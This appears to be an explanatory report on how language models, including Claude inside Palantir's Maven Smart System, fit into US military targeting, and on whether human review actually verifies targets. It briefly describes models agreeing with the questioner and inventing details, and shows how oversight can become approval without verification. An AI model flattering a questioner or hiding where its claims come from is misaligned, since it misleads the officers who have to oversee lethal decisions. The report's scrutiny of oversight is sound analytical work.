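# Language models in military targeting systems: human review and system readiness

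## How military targets are chosen and how AI entered the process

Targeting is how an armed force decides what to attack and with which weapon, and then assesses the results. A targeting pipeline is the chain of people, data and software that leads from a sensor or a report to a strike and its assessment. Since late 2024 the American pipeline has included a large language model, an AI system, trained mostly on text, that answers questions and writes summaries and drafts. The model works inside the Maven Smart System, software from the data company Palantir that US and NATO staff use to view intelligence, manage targets and plan strikes. US forces relied on the system in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026.

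Legislators, inspectors, commanders and anyone else who has to judge a targeting pipeline that contains a language model need to know whether it is safe enough to use and whether human review makes it so. The Maven Smart System is a decision support system, which means that it informs or recommends and does not itself release a weapon. Humans select all targets under Pentagon policy, as Forecast International's *AI in Iran* notes. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that human officers "supposedly" review each target before a strike order goes out. How much assurance this review gives depends on which officer does it and what evidence that officer sees. The arrangements for human review are much older than the software.

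### The targeting cycle

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the doctrine that all the services share, gives the fullest public account of how US forces choose targets. It sets out six phases, which staff repeat continuously and often run in parallel. This section illustrates them with an invented case in which analysts suspect that a warehouse on the edge of a town stores missile parts.

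The cycle starts when the joint force commander, working from guidance by the President and the Secretary of Defense, states the operation's objectives, which kinds of target come first, and how certain an identification must be. The warehouse is of interest only if losing it would set back the enemy in a way that serves those objectives.

The next step is to find and nominate targets. The intelligence staff (the "J-2") and the staffs of the air, land and sea components search for sites, equipment and people that fit the guidance, and any of these staffs can nominate the warehouse. Analysts open an electronic folder on it and record what it is, what it does for the enemy and its exact location. Once the folder meets a minimum standard, the warehouse goes on a list of candidates.

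During vetting, outside agencies such as the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Security Agency review the intelligence and comment on whether the site is what the folder describes. Vetting is optional. The commander requests it when a target carries a high risk of mischaracterisation or may serve civilians as well as soldiers. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against vetting every target, because that would strain the agencies and draw effort away from the risky cases. The agencies' doubts do not bind the commander. This is a reasonable way to use scarce analysts as long as staff can tell which targets are risky, but if everyone wrongly believes with confidence that a site is a military store, nobody will see a reason to request vetting.

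A validation board or similar body then checks whether the candidate fits the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the directives that set out when forces may fight). The board relies on the target folder's description, so if the folder describes a food warehouse as a missile store, the board can do its job properly and still approve the target.

Trained and certified staff estimate civilian harm in the next phase, when specialists called weaponeers match weapons to the target. Their collateral damage estimate covers the harm to civilians and civilian property that the strike would cause besides its intended effect. The August syllabus for the course that qualifies people to make these estimates caps each class at the Joint Staff's own school at 30 students (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2026). The estimate informs the decision but doesn't settle it, since doctrine rules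 out a purely numerical test. If the expected harm exceeds set criteria, the case goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President. Because the estimate covers only harm besides the intended effect, it offers little protection when the wrong target has been chosen.

A military lawyer, the staff judge advocate, reviews the selection of targets and the assignment of forces. The lawyer advises the commander, who makes the decision, on the consequences.

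The air component normally combines everyone's nominations into one ranked draft list, which a coordination board of staff and component representatives may review. The commander, or a delegate, then approves, rejects or changes the list. Formal approval therefore often applies to a list, while the evidence for each target is in supporting folders. The operations staff (the "J-3") turn the approved list into orders for aircraft and other units, up to two days ahead according to Forecast International.

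Before the strike, the unit carrying it out plans the mission in detail, and staff confirm that the target still matters and that its location is correct. If it becomes apparent that the target is no longer lawful, they must cancel or suspend the attack. Afterwards, intelligence and operations staff assess the damage to the target, any collateral damage, whether the weapon worked and whether to strike again. They use these findings in the next round of targeting.

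"Human review" therefore covers at least six jobs, done by the analyst, the outside agency, the validation board, the collateral damage estimator, the lawyer and the commander. The folder holds the intelligence, planning and legal material together, and the later reviewers work largely from what the first analyst put there. If they all rely on the same wrong entry, their reviews are not independent checks.

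### Deliberate and dynamic targets

How thoroughly staff do all this depends on how much time they have. A deliberate target, such as the warehouse, is one that they select and review in advance, and it may stay on a list for years. A dynamic target, such as a missile launcher that drives out of a tunnel, is one that they find, or whose status changes, during operations, usually within the current 24 hours.

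For dynamic targets, staff follow a shortened sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. The fourth step, "target", still includes legal validation, the collateral damage estimate and approval. When an aircraft carries both sensors and weapons, one crew may carry out nearly the whole sequence, with a much shorter approval process. The Joint Chiefs of Staff apply the same general standards of diligence to dynamic targets as to others, but accept that staff may know less about a dynamic target before they strike it.

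The line between deliberate and dynamic targeting is not always clear. Staff may plan a strike on a known target in advance and wait for it to appear, or strike a target that has long been on the list because an opportunity has come up. The danger with a dynamic target is that nobody has had time to check it, while with a deliberate target everyone may be relying on a check made long ago. US doctrine provides for a second check on the day of the strike, using the steps of the dynamic sequence to confirm earlier decisions. Not all allies interpret that duty the same way. In a reservation to *AJP-3.9* (2016), NATO's targeting doctrine, Italy maintains that positive identification has to take place at the execution stage only for dynamic targets.

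### The target database and the no-strike list

Reviewers get much of their information about a site from a target database, the official intelligence record of what the site is and who uses it. In the 2018 doctrine, this is the Modernized Integrated Database, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff describe as the Pentagon's authoritative store of general military and target intelligence worldwide. It covers installations, forces, equipment and population concentrations. Each site has a unique identification number, which software uses to pull data from the database into the target folder. The database replicates continuously between hundreds of points on networks at different classification levels. This gives all users the same information, so an outdated entry also reaches all of them, including any program that reads from the database.

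The no-strike list names places and things that international law or the rules of engagement protect, such as hospitals, schools, religious sites and the embassies of countries outside the war. The intelligence staff maintain the list and are supposed to update it continuously. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSI 3160.01B* (2015), the instruction that governs the list, provides separate procedures for nominating, verifying and approving an entry and for changing its status. A commander who wants to hit something on the list, perhaps because enemy troops have moved in, must first have it removed.

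The no-strike list is partly a legal document and partly a political one. Germany's reservation to the NATO doctrine states that allies may list a site for policy reasons, so an attack on a listed site does not always break the law. Omissions from the list matter more to civilians, because the law still protects an unlisted school but no warning will appear when someone nominates it as a target. The same database holds the target lists and the no-strike lists, so a single wrong description can help put a building on a target list and keep it off a no-strike list.

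### Three legal duties

The law of war lays three duties on those who plan and approve attacks.

- **Distinction:** they may direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects.
- **Proportionality:** they may not attack when the civilian harm they expect would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
- **Precaution:** they must take feasible steps to make sure of the target and to reduce civilian harm, and must call the attack off if the target turns out not to be lawful.

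The Joint Chiefs of Staff quote a treaty that defines a military objective as an object that contributes effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite advantage "under the circumstances ruling at that time". They give the example of a building such as a school, shop or museum, which can become a lawful target if enemy troops take up position inside and may stop being one if they leave. The age of the intelligence therefore matters legally. An attacker relying on a record that was accurate ten years ago cannot meet the duty of distinction unless someone has checked that the record is still accurate.

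### Maven, 2017 to 2026

Computers were part of this process well before Maven. In 2018 the Joint Chiefs of Staff noted that many parts of targeting already ran on software but that no single tool covered all of it, and they warned staff to "avoid the temptation to rely on automation for targeting expertise".

Maven, the Pentagon AI programme that began in 2017, started with a narrower problem. American drones over Iraq and Afghanistan recorded more video than analysts could watch, and some of it was never reviewed. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, cites a 2022 estimate by an executive at the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's imagery. The first Maven software detected and tracked objects in surveillance footage so that people could spend less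 time watching it. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) quotes Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, as saying in a March 2026 demonstration that human watchers "get tired, they get distracted, they miss things". Stanley was arguing for the software, but his point applies just as well to the people who now review what it proposes.

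Google was an early partner in Maven but pulled out in 2018 after its employees protested against working on military AI. Palantir took over and has been the main contractor since. In 2022 the Pentagon split the programme. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency took the imagery work, including the vision models, while the Chief Digital and AI Office paid for the Maven Smart System licences and ran its text functions. "Maven" still refers to the whole programme and the Maven Smart System is one product of it, though press reports often treat the two as the same.

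That product began as a tool for spotting objects and now covers most of the targeting cycle. It combines intelligence feeds on a shared map, tracks targets, proposes which aircraft or unit could strike, and lets a user order the strike and watch the result. Stanley boasted that staff no longer had to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems. He did not mention that each handover, though slow and tedious, had given a person a chance to look at the target again.

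In May 2024 the Pentagon gave Palantir a five-year contract worth up to $480 million. According to Albon (2024), in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*, it would open the Maven Smart System to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations by region or function. A year later the ceiling rose to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. (Sources differ on which contract this was. DefenseScoop treats it as the Maven Smart System's own contract, while CSIS describes a wider Maven contract to which the Pentagon added the system that autumn.) Both figures are the most the Pentagon was prepared to spend, not what it had spent. In a further memo in August 2026, the Pentagon directed up to $244 million to Palantir without competition and told agencies to find uses for the company's software. The memo did not mention the justifications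 that such awards require, according to Wakeman (2026), in *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work*.

User numbers rose faster still. The system reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, put the figure at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. At those rates, the number doubled about every six months until the war and about every eight months since. The count covers everybody on the system, which by September 2026 included people working on logistics, readiness and budgets, as Edwards (2026) reports in *Cameron Stanley*. The number of users who nominate or review targets would be the useful figure for judging human review, but it is not public.

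NATO's communications and information agency acquired the system in March 2025, so its strengths and faults are no longer an American matter only.

On 9 March 2026, in the second week of the Iran war, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make the Maven Smart System a "program of record", a permanent programme with its own line in the budget, by the end of September. Every combatant command was already using it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). In the memo, which DefenseScoop obtained, Feinberg moved oversight of the system from the geospatial agency to the Chief Digital and AI Office and promised "rigorous testing and evaluation standards" and clear lines of accountability. He also allowed officials to adjust the timetable for any transition task that would delay delivery of the system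 to the forces, which suggests that delivery would take priority over testing and accountability if they conflicted. Emelia Probasco, who studies military AI at Georgetown University, called the schedule aggressive for a programme that had grown so much so quickly.

The forces adopted the system before using it in a war. The decision to make it a regular program, with the accompanying testing, came only during that war.

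On 1 October 2026, the Marine Corps opened the Maven Smart System to authorised personnel at every level, including reserves, on any network they are permitted to use. Until then, only certain commands had access, and only on the military's secret-level network. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some 5,500 Marines worked in the system in one month that summer. According to *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026), the Corps told its commands to name someone to lead the introduction and said that an updated implementation plan would follow separately.

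The programme's founding memo promised clear accountability, but it is now hard to say who runs it. The Chief Digital and AI Office became the Super Intelligence Office after an executive order in September 2026 told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The new name does not reflect a technical advance. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the office's new website lists only its two top officials, and that in November the Pentagon would not confirm who directs the Maven Smart System. An anonymous source told her that Army Colonel Molly Solsbury, the last publicly named director, no longer holds the post.

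### Computer vision and language models

The system now uses two different kinds of AI, computer vision and language models, and public argument about "AI targeting" often fails to distinguish them. Developers train a vision model on labelled pictures, often for one narrow task, and it then marks what it recognises in new ones. In the Maven Smart System, the model draws a yellow box around a possible target in drone or satellite video, and an analyst can confirm or reject it. This was Maven's original purpose in 2017, and it requires no language model.

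A language model works on text and is trained on a very broad range of it, including web pages, books and computer code, so it can do many tasks it wasn't specifically trained for. An officer can ask it a question in ordinary English or have it summarize a set of reports. Maven gained a language model late, through a November 2024 partnership between Palantir and the AI company Anthropic. Forecast International stresses that Anthropic's model, Claude, does not do the object detection.

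A language model can call other tools, so it can tell an officer what a vision system detected in an image without examining the image itself. The surrounding software gives the model a set of functions, such as a database search. The model writes a request in a fixed format, the software runs it and returns the result, and the model uses that result in its answer. In a Palantir demonstration from March 2026, described by CSIS, detections from an outside vision system went into the Maven Smart System, and a language-model assistant then answered questions about them. A former Maven technology chief has also described language models taking in thousands of such detections and looking for patterns over time.

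Adding a language model changes what the reviewer has to check. When a vision model mislabels a truck, the label and the truck appear on the same screen, so a trained reviewer has a fair chance of seeing the mistake. A mistaken sentence from a language model may be based on a dozen reports, a vision model's uncertain label and a database entry of unknown age. To check it, the reviewer needs the access and time to go back to those sources.

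## Establishing what the language model does

The same language model can summarize a report for one officer and rank targets for another, depending on how staff have set up the software around it. Anyone judging the Maven Smart System therefore needs to know which records the model can search, whether it can change them and who reads its output. Most of those settings are secret. Palantir's public manuals and demonstrations give a fair idea of what the software can do, but they show much less about what American staff did with the model in Iran.

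### How the model connects to the Maven Smart System

Palantir connects language models to the Maven Smart System through its Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP). According to Palantir's *Foundry platform summary for LLMs*, updated in July 2026, AIP provides secure connections to models, tools for building assistants, finished applications and a framework for evaluating them. Another company supplies the model. Commercial customers choose one from a catalogue, but few models run on the classified networks that the Maven Smart System uses. Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on those networks, and according to CSIS, Claude powered the system's language-model functions from the start. The system may have changed models since the spring, when the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and began to replace Claude. A federal judge permanently blocked the label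 in August, according to *Federal Court Strikes Down Pentagon AI Ban, Clearing Path For Palantir* (Prior, 2026).

The model works on data that Palantir's software has already organised in a layer called the Ontology. There, a warehouse would be one object, with properties such as its location, its description and the date it was last reviewed. Whoever builds an assistant decides which objects the model can reach. The *Tools* page of Palantir's product manual lists six kinds of tool that a model can call. One of them, the object query, lets the builder specify which types of object the model may search and which of their properties it may use.

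This setting can make a true answer misleading. Suppose an officer asks whether any protected sites are near the warehouse, but the assistant's builder has not given it access to the no-strike list. The model may answer that it found none, and the officer cannot tell from that answer that the model never searched the no-strike list.

Another tool, called an action, lets the model change a record. The builder can set an action to run automatically or only after the user confirms it. A reply in the Palantir user forum thread *How does an Action Type Tool work in Palantir AIP?* explains that in manual mode, the assistant fills in the required fields and asks the user to confirm. Manual mode is safer, but an officer who confirms a completed form has done less thinking than one who had to fill it in.

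A model's text can also enter the records before anyone asks it a question. Palantir's *Platform overview* describes running a language model over incoming data to classify, summarise or translate it, or to pick out names and places. The results can become "proposals" that operators review and approve. Palantir presents this as a way to avoid waiting for a live answer. Unless the software labels the model's sentences in a target's record, a reviewer cannot tell them from an analyst's own.

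These pages all describe Palantir's general product. The settings for the Maven Smart System are not public, so an inspector would have to ask for them for each assistant separately.

Staff see the results on the same map-based screen that shows detections and sensor feeds. US Central Command, which ran the Iran campaign, was feeding 179 data sources into its version by 2024. Analysts used to consult separate terminals, sometimes carrying printouts between them, so they knew that information from the signals terminal came from signals. The shared screen helps people who spent most of their day gathering data, but it shows them where a fact came from only if the designers chose to display that.

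### The Maven tools

Palantir has not published its manuals for the Maven Smart System, but CSIS reviewed some of the company's documents and named several tools that use a language model.

Maven Threads lets users upload and analyze documents. Its answers can only be as good as the documents the user selects, so a later reviewer needs to know which ones the user left out.

Maven Agent Studio supplies interactive assistants that can use an organisation's own information and tools. The commercial equivalent had the same name until Palantir renamed it. Palantir's *AIP Chatbot Studio* now calls the commercial assistants "chatbots" instead of "agents". The new term understates their abilities, since they can still write to records as well as read them.

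With Maven Logic, users can build, test and release functions that run on a language model without writing code. A staff officer with no programming training could, for example, make a button that extracts locations from reports, and colleagues could use it without seeing the instructions behind it. One approved model may therefore be used in many small tools, each of which can fail in different ways.

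The policy library is part of a feature called Machine-Assisted Disclosure, which helps staff decide what intelligence they may share with allies. The feature tracks disclosure policy, processes requests and automatically sends releasable products to partner networks. A wrong output could expose a secret source or withhold a warning that an ally needed, such as a report that civilians had moved into a building. A disclosure officer can check the output against the policy text, provided this happens before the software sends the product.

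CSIS raises the possibility that language models may also help write the Maven Smart System's own code, but neither the government nor its contractors have confirmed it. Targeting staff reviewing a site would have no way to spot a fault that a model introduced into the code.

### Six roles for a language model

With these tools, a model can perform tasks ranging from fetching a document to writing an argument for an attack. The roles below are ordered from the least to the most direct influence on the decision, again using the invented warehouse as the example.

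**Retrieving and summarising documents.** A bad summary might state that the warehouse holds missile parts without mentioning that the report is nine years old, or it might merge two warehouses with similar names. The reviewer can catch both mistakes by opening the originals. Missing reports are harder to catch, because every sentence in the summary may be accurate even though the search missed the one report that mentions a food charity. To catch this, the reviewer has to run a separate search, which takes time.

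Some tools in this group have little to do with targets. In July 2026 the Marine Corps began requiring all its units to report their activities through ODIN, a tool inside the Maven Smart System (Terrill, 2026, *Marines expand use of Maven with new AI operational reporting tool*). Marines enter data points instead of writing reports, and AI tools (Terrill does not specify a language model) combine them on a dashboard for commanders. This saves a lot of paperwork, but it may lose context that a written report would include, such as what a patrol had been unable to see. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, warns that as such tools spread through office and operational systems they come to seem normal, and speed may take priority over human consideration.

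When a language model is used to answer questions, the wording of the question affects the answer. In the podcast *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a history of Maven, notes that AI models tend to agree with the questioner. An officer who asks what evidence shows that a warehouse holds missile parts is likely to get only supporting evidence. The model may also invent a detail. To check the answer, a reviewer can look up the site's entry in the target database by its identification number, read the reports behind the answer and ask for evidence against the claim.

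Manson adds that developers can make a model check its own answer before displaying it. This should remove some mistakes, but the second pass uses the same model and usually the same records, so it doesn't count as verification, which requires evidence independent of the recommendation.

**Finding patterns in detections.** Sean Batir, the former Maven technology chief who described this use, also told Manson that language models can help analysts interpret an enemy's intent. But a pattern in the detections can come from the sensors or the vision model instead of from enemy activity. If a drone passes over the warehouse only on Tuesdays, trucks will seem to gather there only on Tuesdays. If a vision model mistakes the same bus for a launcher 50 times, the site can look like a busy launch site. No single document will expose such an error, so the reviewer needs the flight schedule, a sample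 of the original images and an ordinary count of the detections. A claim about the enemy's intent is even harder to verify, because there may be nothing to check it against until the enemy acts.

A language model that ranks nominated targets might place a warehouse near the top because its target folder is long and vividly written, even though the commander has given priority to air defences. The reviewer can compare the list with the commander's written guidance, and can also resubmit the same targets in a different order, which should not change a sound ranking. Ordinary software that scores targets by a fixed formula is easier to audit because anyone can inspect the weights. Ranking errors also affect the review itself, since busy staff will probably give most attention to the targets at the top.

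**Proposing courses of action.** A course of action is a plan for dealing with the target, including which unit would strike and with what. In a 2023 demonstration of capabilities it was still planning, Palantir showed an analyst asking an assistant about the battlefield and receiving proposed courses of action. In a March 2026 blog post, the company described an assistant that took in detections from drones and recommended next steps. If a plan relies on an aircraft without enough fuel, the error is fairly harmless because the unit's own status report will reveal it. A list that offers only strikes is worse. Planners can compare the list with options they drew up themselves, including keeping watch for another day.

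**Drafting the case for a strike.** The model would write the text that the lawyer and commander read. No public account describes the Maven Smart System doing this, though AIP's pre-filled forms come close. A bad draft might cite three reports as confirmation when all three repeat one informant. It would probably still read well, and officers are used to taking a well-organised argument as a sign that its author has studied the evidence. Someone who did not request the draft should check it against the original reports and look for what it leaves out.

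These roles are ordered by how close their output is to the decision, not by how much harm an error can do. If a summary leaves out the date of a report, the mistake can carry through to the ranking, the plan and the draft. An officer may also use the model in several of these roles in one conversation without noticing.

### From detection to approval

Public demonstrations show enough of the software to trace an invented target through it. The first steps don't use a language model. A drone films a truck beside a warehouse. A vision model draws a yellow box around the truck and labels it a missile launcher. An analyst then looks at the picture and confirms or rejects the label.

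Ordinary software then places the truck on the map and retrieves the records of nearby sites, including the warehouse. This kind of database work existed long before Maven.

The analyst asks an assistant what is known about the location. The language model turns the question into a search request, and the software returns a database entry and four reports. The model condenses these into a paragraph that describes the warehouse as a suspected missile store. The suspicion comes from one of the reports, and the other three are about the road.

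Next, a person decides to treat the detection as a possible target. In the Pentagon demonstration quoted in Truthdig's *Palantir's 'Workflow' of AI-Directed Death*, an official does this with "left click, right click, left click". The software then moves the detection into a targeting workflow as a nominated target, and people consider whether to destroy it. The clicks themselves don't require the user to have read the four reports.

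The software then compares the aircraft and units that could strike, using the time each would need, its distance and its fuel. CSIS describes this as a recommendation algorithm. The calculations don't need a language model, though one could explain the options in prose or suggest others. Under US doctrine, the weaponeer, the collateral damage estimator and the lawyer must still do their work before the commander approves or rejects the strike.

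By then the commander may be looking at a labelled picture, a ranked set of options and a paragraph about the site. The language model wrote only the paragraph, but that is the part that explains what the site is.

In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson gave Hendrix (2026) a rough measure of the shift in human work. The developers of the Maven Smart System counted six points in their decision loop where a human took part. Computers were replacing humans at three of them, and at one a human was becoming a supervisor. Manson did this reporting in 2023 and 2024, and Claude arrived only at the end of 2024, so vision models and ordinary software must account for much of the change, and removing the language model would not undo it.

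### What Claude did in the Iran war

News reports differ over whether Claude chose targets in Iran, but they differ less when their claims about Claude are separated from their claims about the Maven Smart System.

The strongest claims come from the Washington Post. Its first account, in early March, appears in The News International's *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026). Three people familiar with the Maven Smart System told the Post that the system was helping to provide targeting and target priorities in real time. Two of them said that Claude, paired with the system, was in daily use across most of the military. A week later, the Post reported that during the planning "Maven" had suggested targets, issued their coordinates and ranked them by importance. That story also ran as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). In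 it, two people familiar with Maven's use said that the pairing with Claude was speeding up the campaign. The Post spoke to more than a dozen people for the story, all anonymous. Anthropic and Palantir declined to comment.

In these passages, Maven suggests and ranks targets, and Claude is a component. Other outlets blurred the distinction between Maven and Claude. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* repeats the Post's claim about the system under a headline about Claude. Klare goes further, writing that commanders can use "the combined system" to list targets by type, rank them by strategic importance and produce new lists after each round of damage reports. He may be right, but he names no source.

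The New York Times gave a narrower account, available in the Oman Observer as *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026). It states that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with the Maven Smart System and other software to identify "points of interest" for intelligence officers. The Times does not attribute this statement to anyone, although people often cite it as an official denial. Officials did tell the Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistaken strike on a school in Minab, but that is a separate claim.

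Nobody has published a definition of "point of interest" that would settle how closely Claude was involved in choosing targets. A Central Command spokesperson also used the phrase, telling Manson that a variety of AI tools helped to generate points of interest. Manson recalls that in 2022, American staff passing locations to Ukraine called them "points of information" and kept them just short of the legal definition of a target. The Ukrainians sometimes acted on them within seconds. If "point of interest" was used in a similar way in 2026, Claude could have helped to pick out places that officers then struck, and it would still be accurate to say that Claude did not directly create targets.

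The most modest description is in the news site Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). It says that the Maven Smart System can suggest targets and help rank priorities, while Claude "quickly scans and summarizes relevant documents". Albergotti's sources are former military officials and people familiar with aspects of the campaign, though he doesn't attribute this sentence to any of them. He also reports that AI currently helps mostly with unknown or moving targets, and that the military had built up its list of fixed targets in Iran over decades. If so, many of the sites were listed before Claude existed. The Post's sources say that staff added hundreds more locations to the target set in the weeks before the war. Whether a language model helped find those locations is not public.

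Forecast International gives another account, in which Claude coordinates the other modules and does not directly recommend targets. The claim about coordination comes from the Economist journalist Shashank Joshi, and Forecast International concedes that how Claude does this is unspecified and that its own picture of Maven is "somewhat speculative". It makes a better supporting argument that the software for combining data and assessing damage is older than language models, so the Maven Smart System could presumably run without Claude, with staff doing more steps by hand.

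Manson's reporting falls between these accounts. She told Bateman that language models were speeding up the processes that lead to a decision, not finding targets through computer vision. She has separately confirmed that vision models and Claude were in use in Iran. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, acknowledged "a variety of advanced AI tools" without naming any, and promised that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot.

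There is good evidence that staff routinely used Claude inside a system that suggested and ranked targets, but only weak evidence that Claude itself did the suggesting or ranking. The reports that come closest to claiming it did are further from the original sources than the others. An anonymous official's estimate that language models make targeting five times faster does not show that Claude ranked targets, because summarising could save as much time. The possibility that Claude only summarised documents is not very reassuring, because a hurried officer reads the summaries in place of the documents.

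The missing evidence would include the log of requests to the model, the records it could search, the actions it could run without confirmation and the number of target folders that contained its text. Only the military is likely to have all of this. Manson questions how much Anthropic could see of its model's use on classified networks, and says that in her experience with Maven no supplier gets a full view.

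### Language models in other forces' systems

NATO is the closest comparison, since it bought a version of the same product. DefenseScoop reported that NATO, announcing the purchase in April 2025, said the system would use AI applications including large language models, and named intelligence fusion and targeting among the purposes. The announcement did not specify which functions would use a language model. NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) places the system in Allied Command Operations, the part of NATO that runs its military operations.

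NATO declared its version of the Maven Smart System fully operational on 22 June 2026. The officer in charge said that staff could now use it "for everything, including exercises, missions and activities" (Rozouvan, *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*). NATO is also adding software from other companies. The military communications association AFCEA reports that organisers chose ten European prototypes for integration from 425 applications. A NATO reviewer may soon have to judge outputs from a dozen developers on one screen.

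Five people told the Washington Post that the Israeli and American militaries were both using Palantir's Maven in the war. The Post links Claude only to the American version, and it could not establish how much the two countries used the system for joint operations. Its report therefore does not show that a language model was used in Israeli targeting.

Polly Scully, who leads Palantir's British defence business, told Rozouvan in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* that the company's platform lets a military choose how far to automate targeting within the law. In trials, a soldier approved a target and passed it on with a phone or tablet. In another example, the software sends a message to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot confirms the engagement by releasing the missile. None of these steps requires a language model, so a force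 that banned language models from targeting could still automate most of the path from sensor to weapon.

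## Deciding what the human reviewer is responsible for

The systems described so far all leave the final consent to a person, which officials usually call having a human "in the loop". With a human in the loop, the machine waits for a person's approval before acting. With a human "on the loop", it acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human "out of the loop", it acts and nobody can intervene.

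These labels specify who can start or stop an action, but not what that person has checked. Suppose two officers are each deciding on the warehouse in the invented example. One opens the four reports behind the language model's paragraph and finds that only one of them mentions missiles. The other reads only the paragraph before clicking. Both officers are in the loop, and a log of their clicks would look the same.

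The labels also apply to only one step at a time. An officer who approves a strike is in the loop for that decision, but may have had no part in the earlier steps, when software searched the records, missed some and ranked the sites.

It helps to separate approval from verification. Approval is a person's formal consent to a strike, whatever checking came before it. Verification means checking that a target is what it is said to be, against evidence independent of the recommendation. Either can happen without the other. A commander can approve a list of 50 targets when nobody has rechecked what the buildings are. An analyst can discover that a warehouse on the list now belongs to a food charity but have no authority to remove it. Oversight needs both, and a way for the analyst's discovery to reach the commander before the strike.

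The hard part of verifying a recommendation is finding independent evidence. If the model took its description of the warehouse from the target database, looking the site up there shows only that the model copied the entry correctly. A recent photograph might show that the entry is wrong. A reviewer can ask whether a single mistake could have produced both the recommendation and the evidence for it. If it could, the reviewer still needs independent evidence to verify the recommendation.

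Congress has mostly asked whether a person approves strikes, and its members disagree about the answer. NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* reports that Mike Rogers, who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said in March 2026 that Congress did not have enough detail to know whether a person always does. "I'm not looking for detail like that," he added. Rob Wittman, a Republican on the same committee, was confident that a human always decides whether to use a weapon. Wittman may well be right, but a human can make that decision without verifying the target.

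### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's main policy on human judgment and weapons is Directive 3000.09, first issued in November 2012. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the original guidelines were meant to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", attacks on people or things the operators did not mean to hit. A badly chosen target is a different problem. If an officer orders a strike on a warehouse and the missile hits it, the engagement was intended, even if the warehouse turns out to be full of food.

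Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, after someone switches it on, it can choose its own targets and attack them with no more input from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets that an operator has chosen for it. Developers must design both kinds so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" (January 2023 revision, quoted in Human Rights Watch, 2023).

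The directive does not ban any type of weapon. Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the 2023 revision, stressed that it instead "lays out requirements" (Breaking Defense, 2023). Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, and the Pentagon set up a working group to support those officials. Autonomous cyber tools are exempt (DefenseScoop, 2023). Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official who helped shape the policy, described it to Lee (2026), in *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI*, as additional technical and procedural scrutiny for any autonomous weapon the military chooses to build.

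Human Rights Watch objected that neither the 2012 nor the 2023 version makes clear what level of judgment is "appropriate" or who decides. It also noted that the 2023 version replaced "shall", the usual word for a legal obligation, with "will". An unnamed Pentagon official attributed the change to the department's style guide.

One reason to keep the phrase flexible is that a gun with only seconds to stop a missile heading for a ship cannot wait for the kind of review that staff can give an air strike on a building. But a policy could set different levels for different uses, and the Pentagon has not done so clearly. Liang (2026) also points out in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the phrase has lacked a clear definition.

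Officials sometimes overstate what the directive contains. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. Yet the directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can function without the operator after activation.

Senator Mark Kelly, a former Navy pilot, raised this gap at a Senate hearing in the first days of the Iran war. His office published the transcript in *In SASC Hearing, Kelly Presses on AI-Enabled Drone Strikes and Human Oversight*. Kelly argued that the wording does not necessarily require a human to be present when a system selects or engages a target. Major General Steven Marks answered that every system must comply with the law of armed conflict. That is correct, but the law assigns duties to the people who plan and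 carry out attacks without specifying which screen they must look at, or when.

### The gap for decision support systems

Kelly was asking about drones. The Maven Smart System is even further from the weapons the directive was written for, because it does not release anything. If an officer uses it to order a missile strike on the warehouse, the directive may cover the missile, but it sets no rules for the paragraph that led the officer to believe the warehouse held missile parts. It does not specify whether staff must label that paragraph as a model's work, how old the underlying reports may be, or who has to open them.

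Other rules still apply, including the rules of engagement, the law of war and the joint targeting doctrine. The doctrine assigns the reviews, but it dates from 2018, about six years before a language model entered the pipeline, so it does not account for the possibility that one program might write the text for all of them.

In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that officials still apply the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon system to the drone or munition, although it describes a function, selecting and engaging targets, that software can also perform. They would apply the definition to any software agent that can do this without further human intervention.

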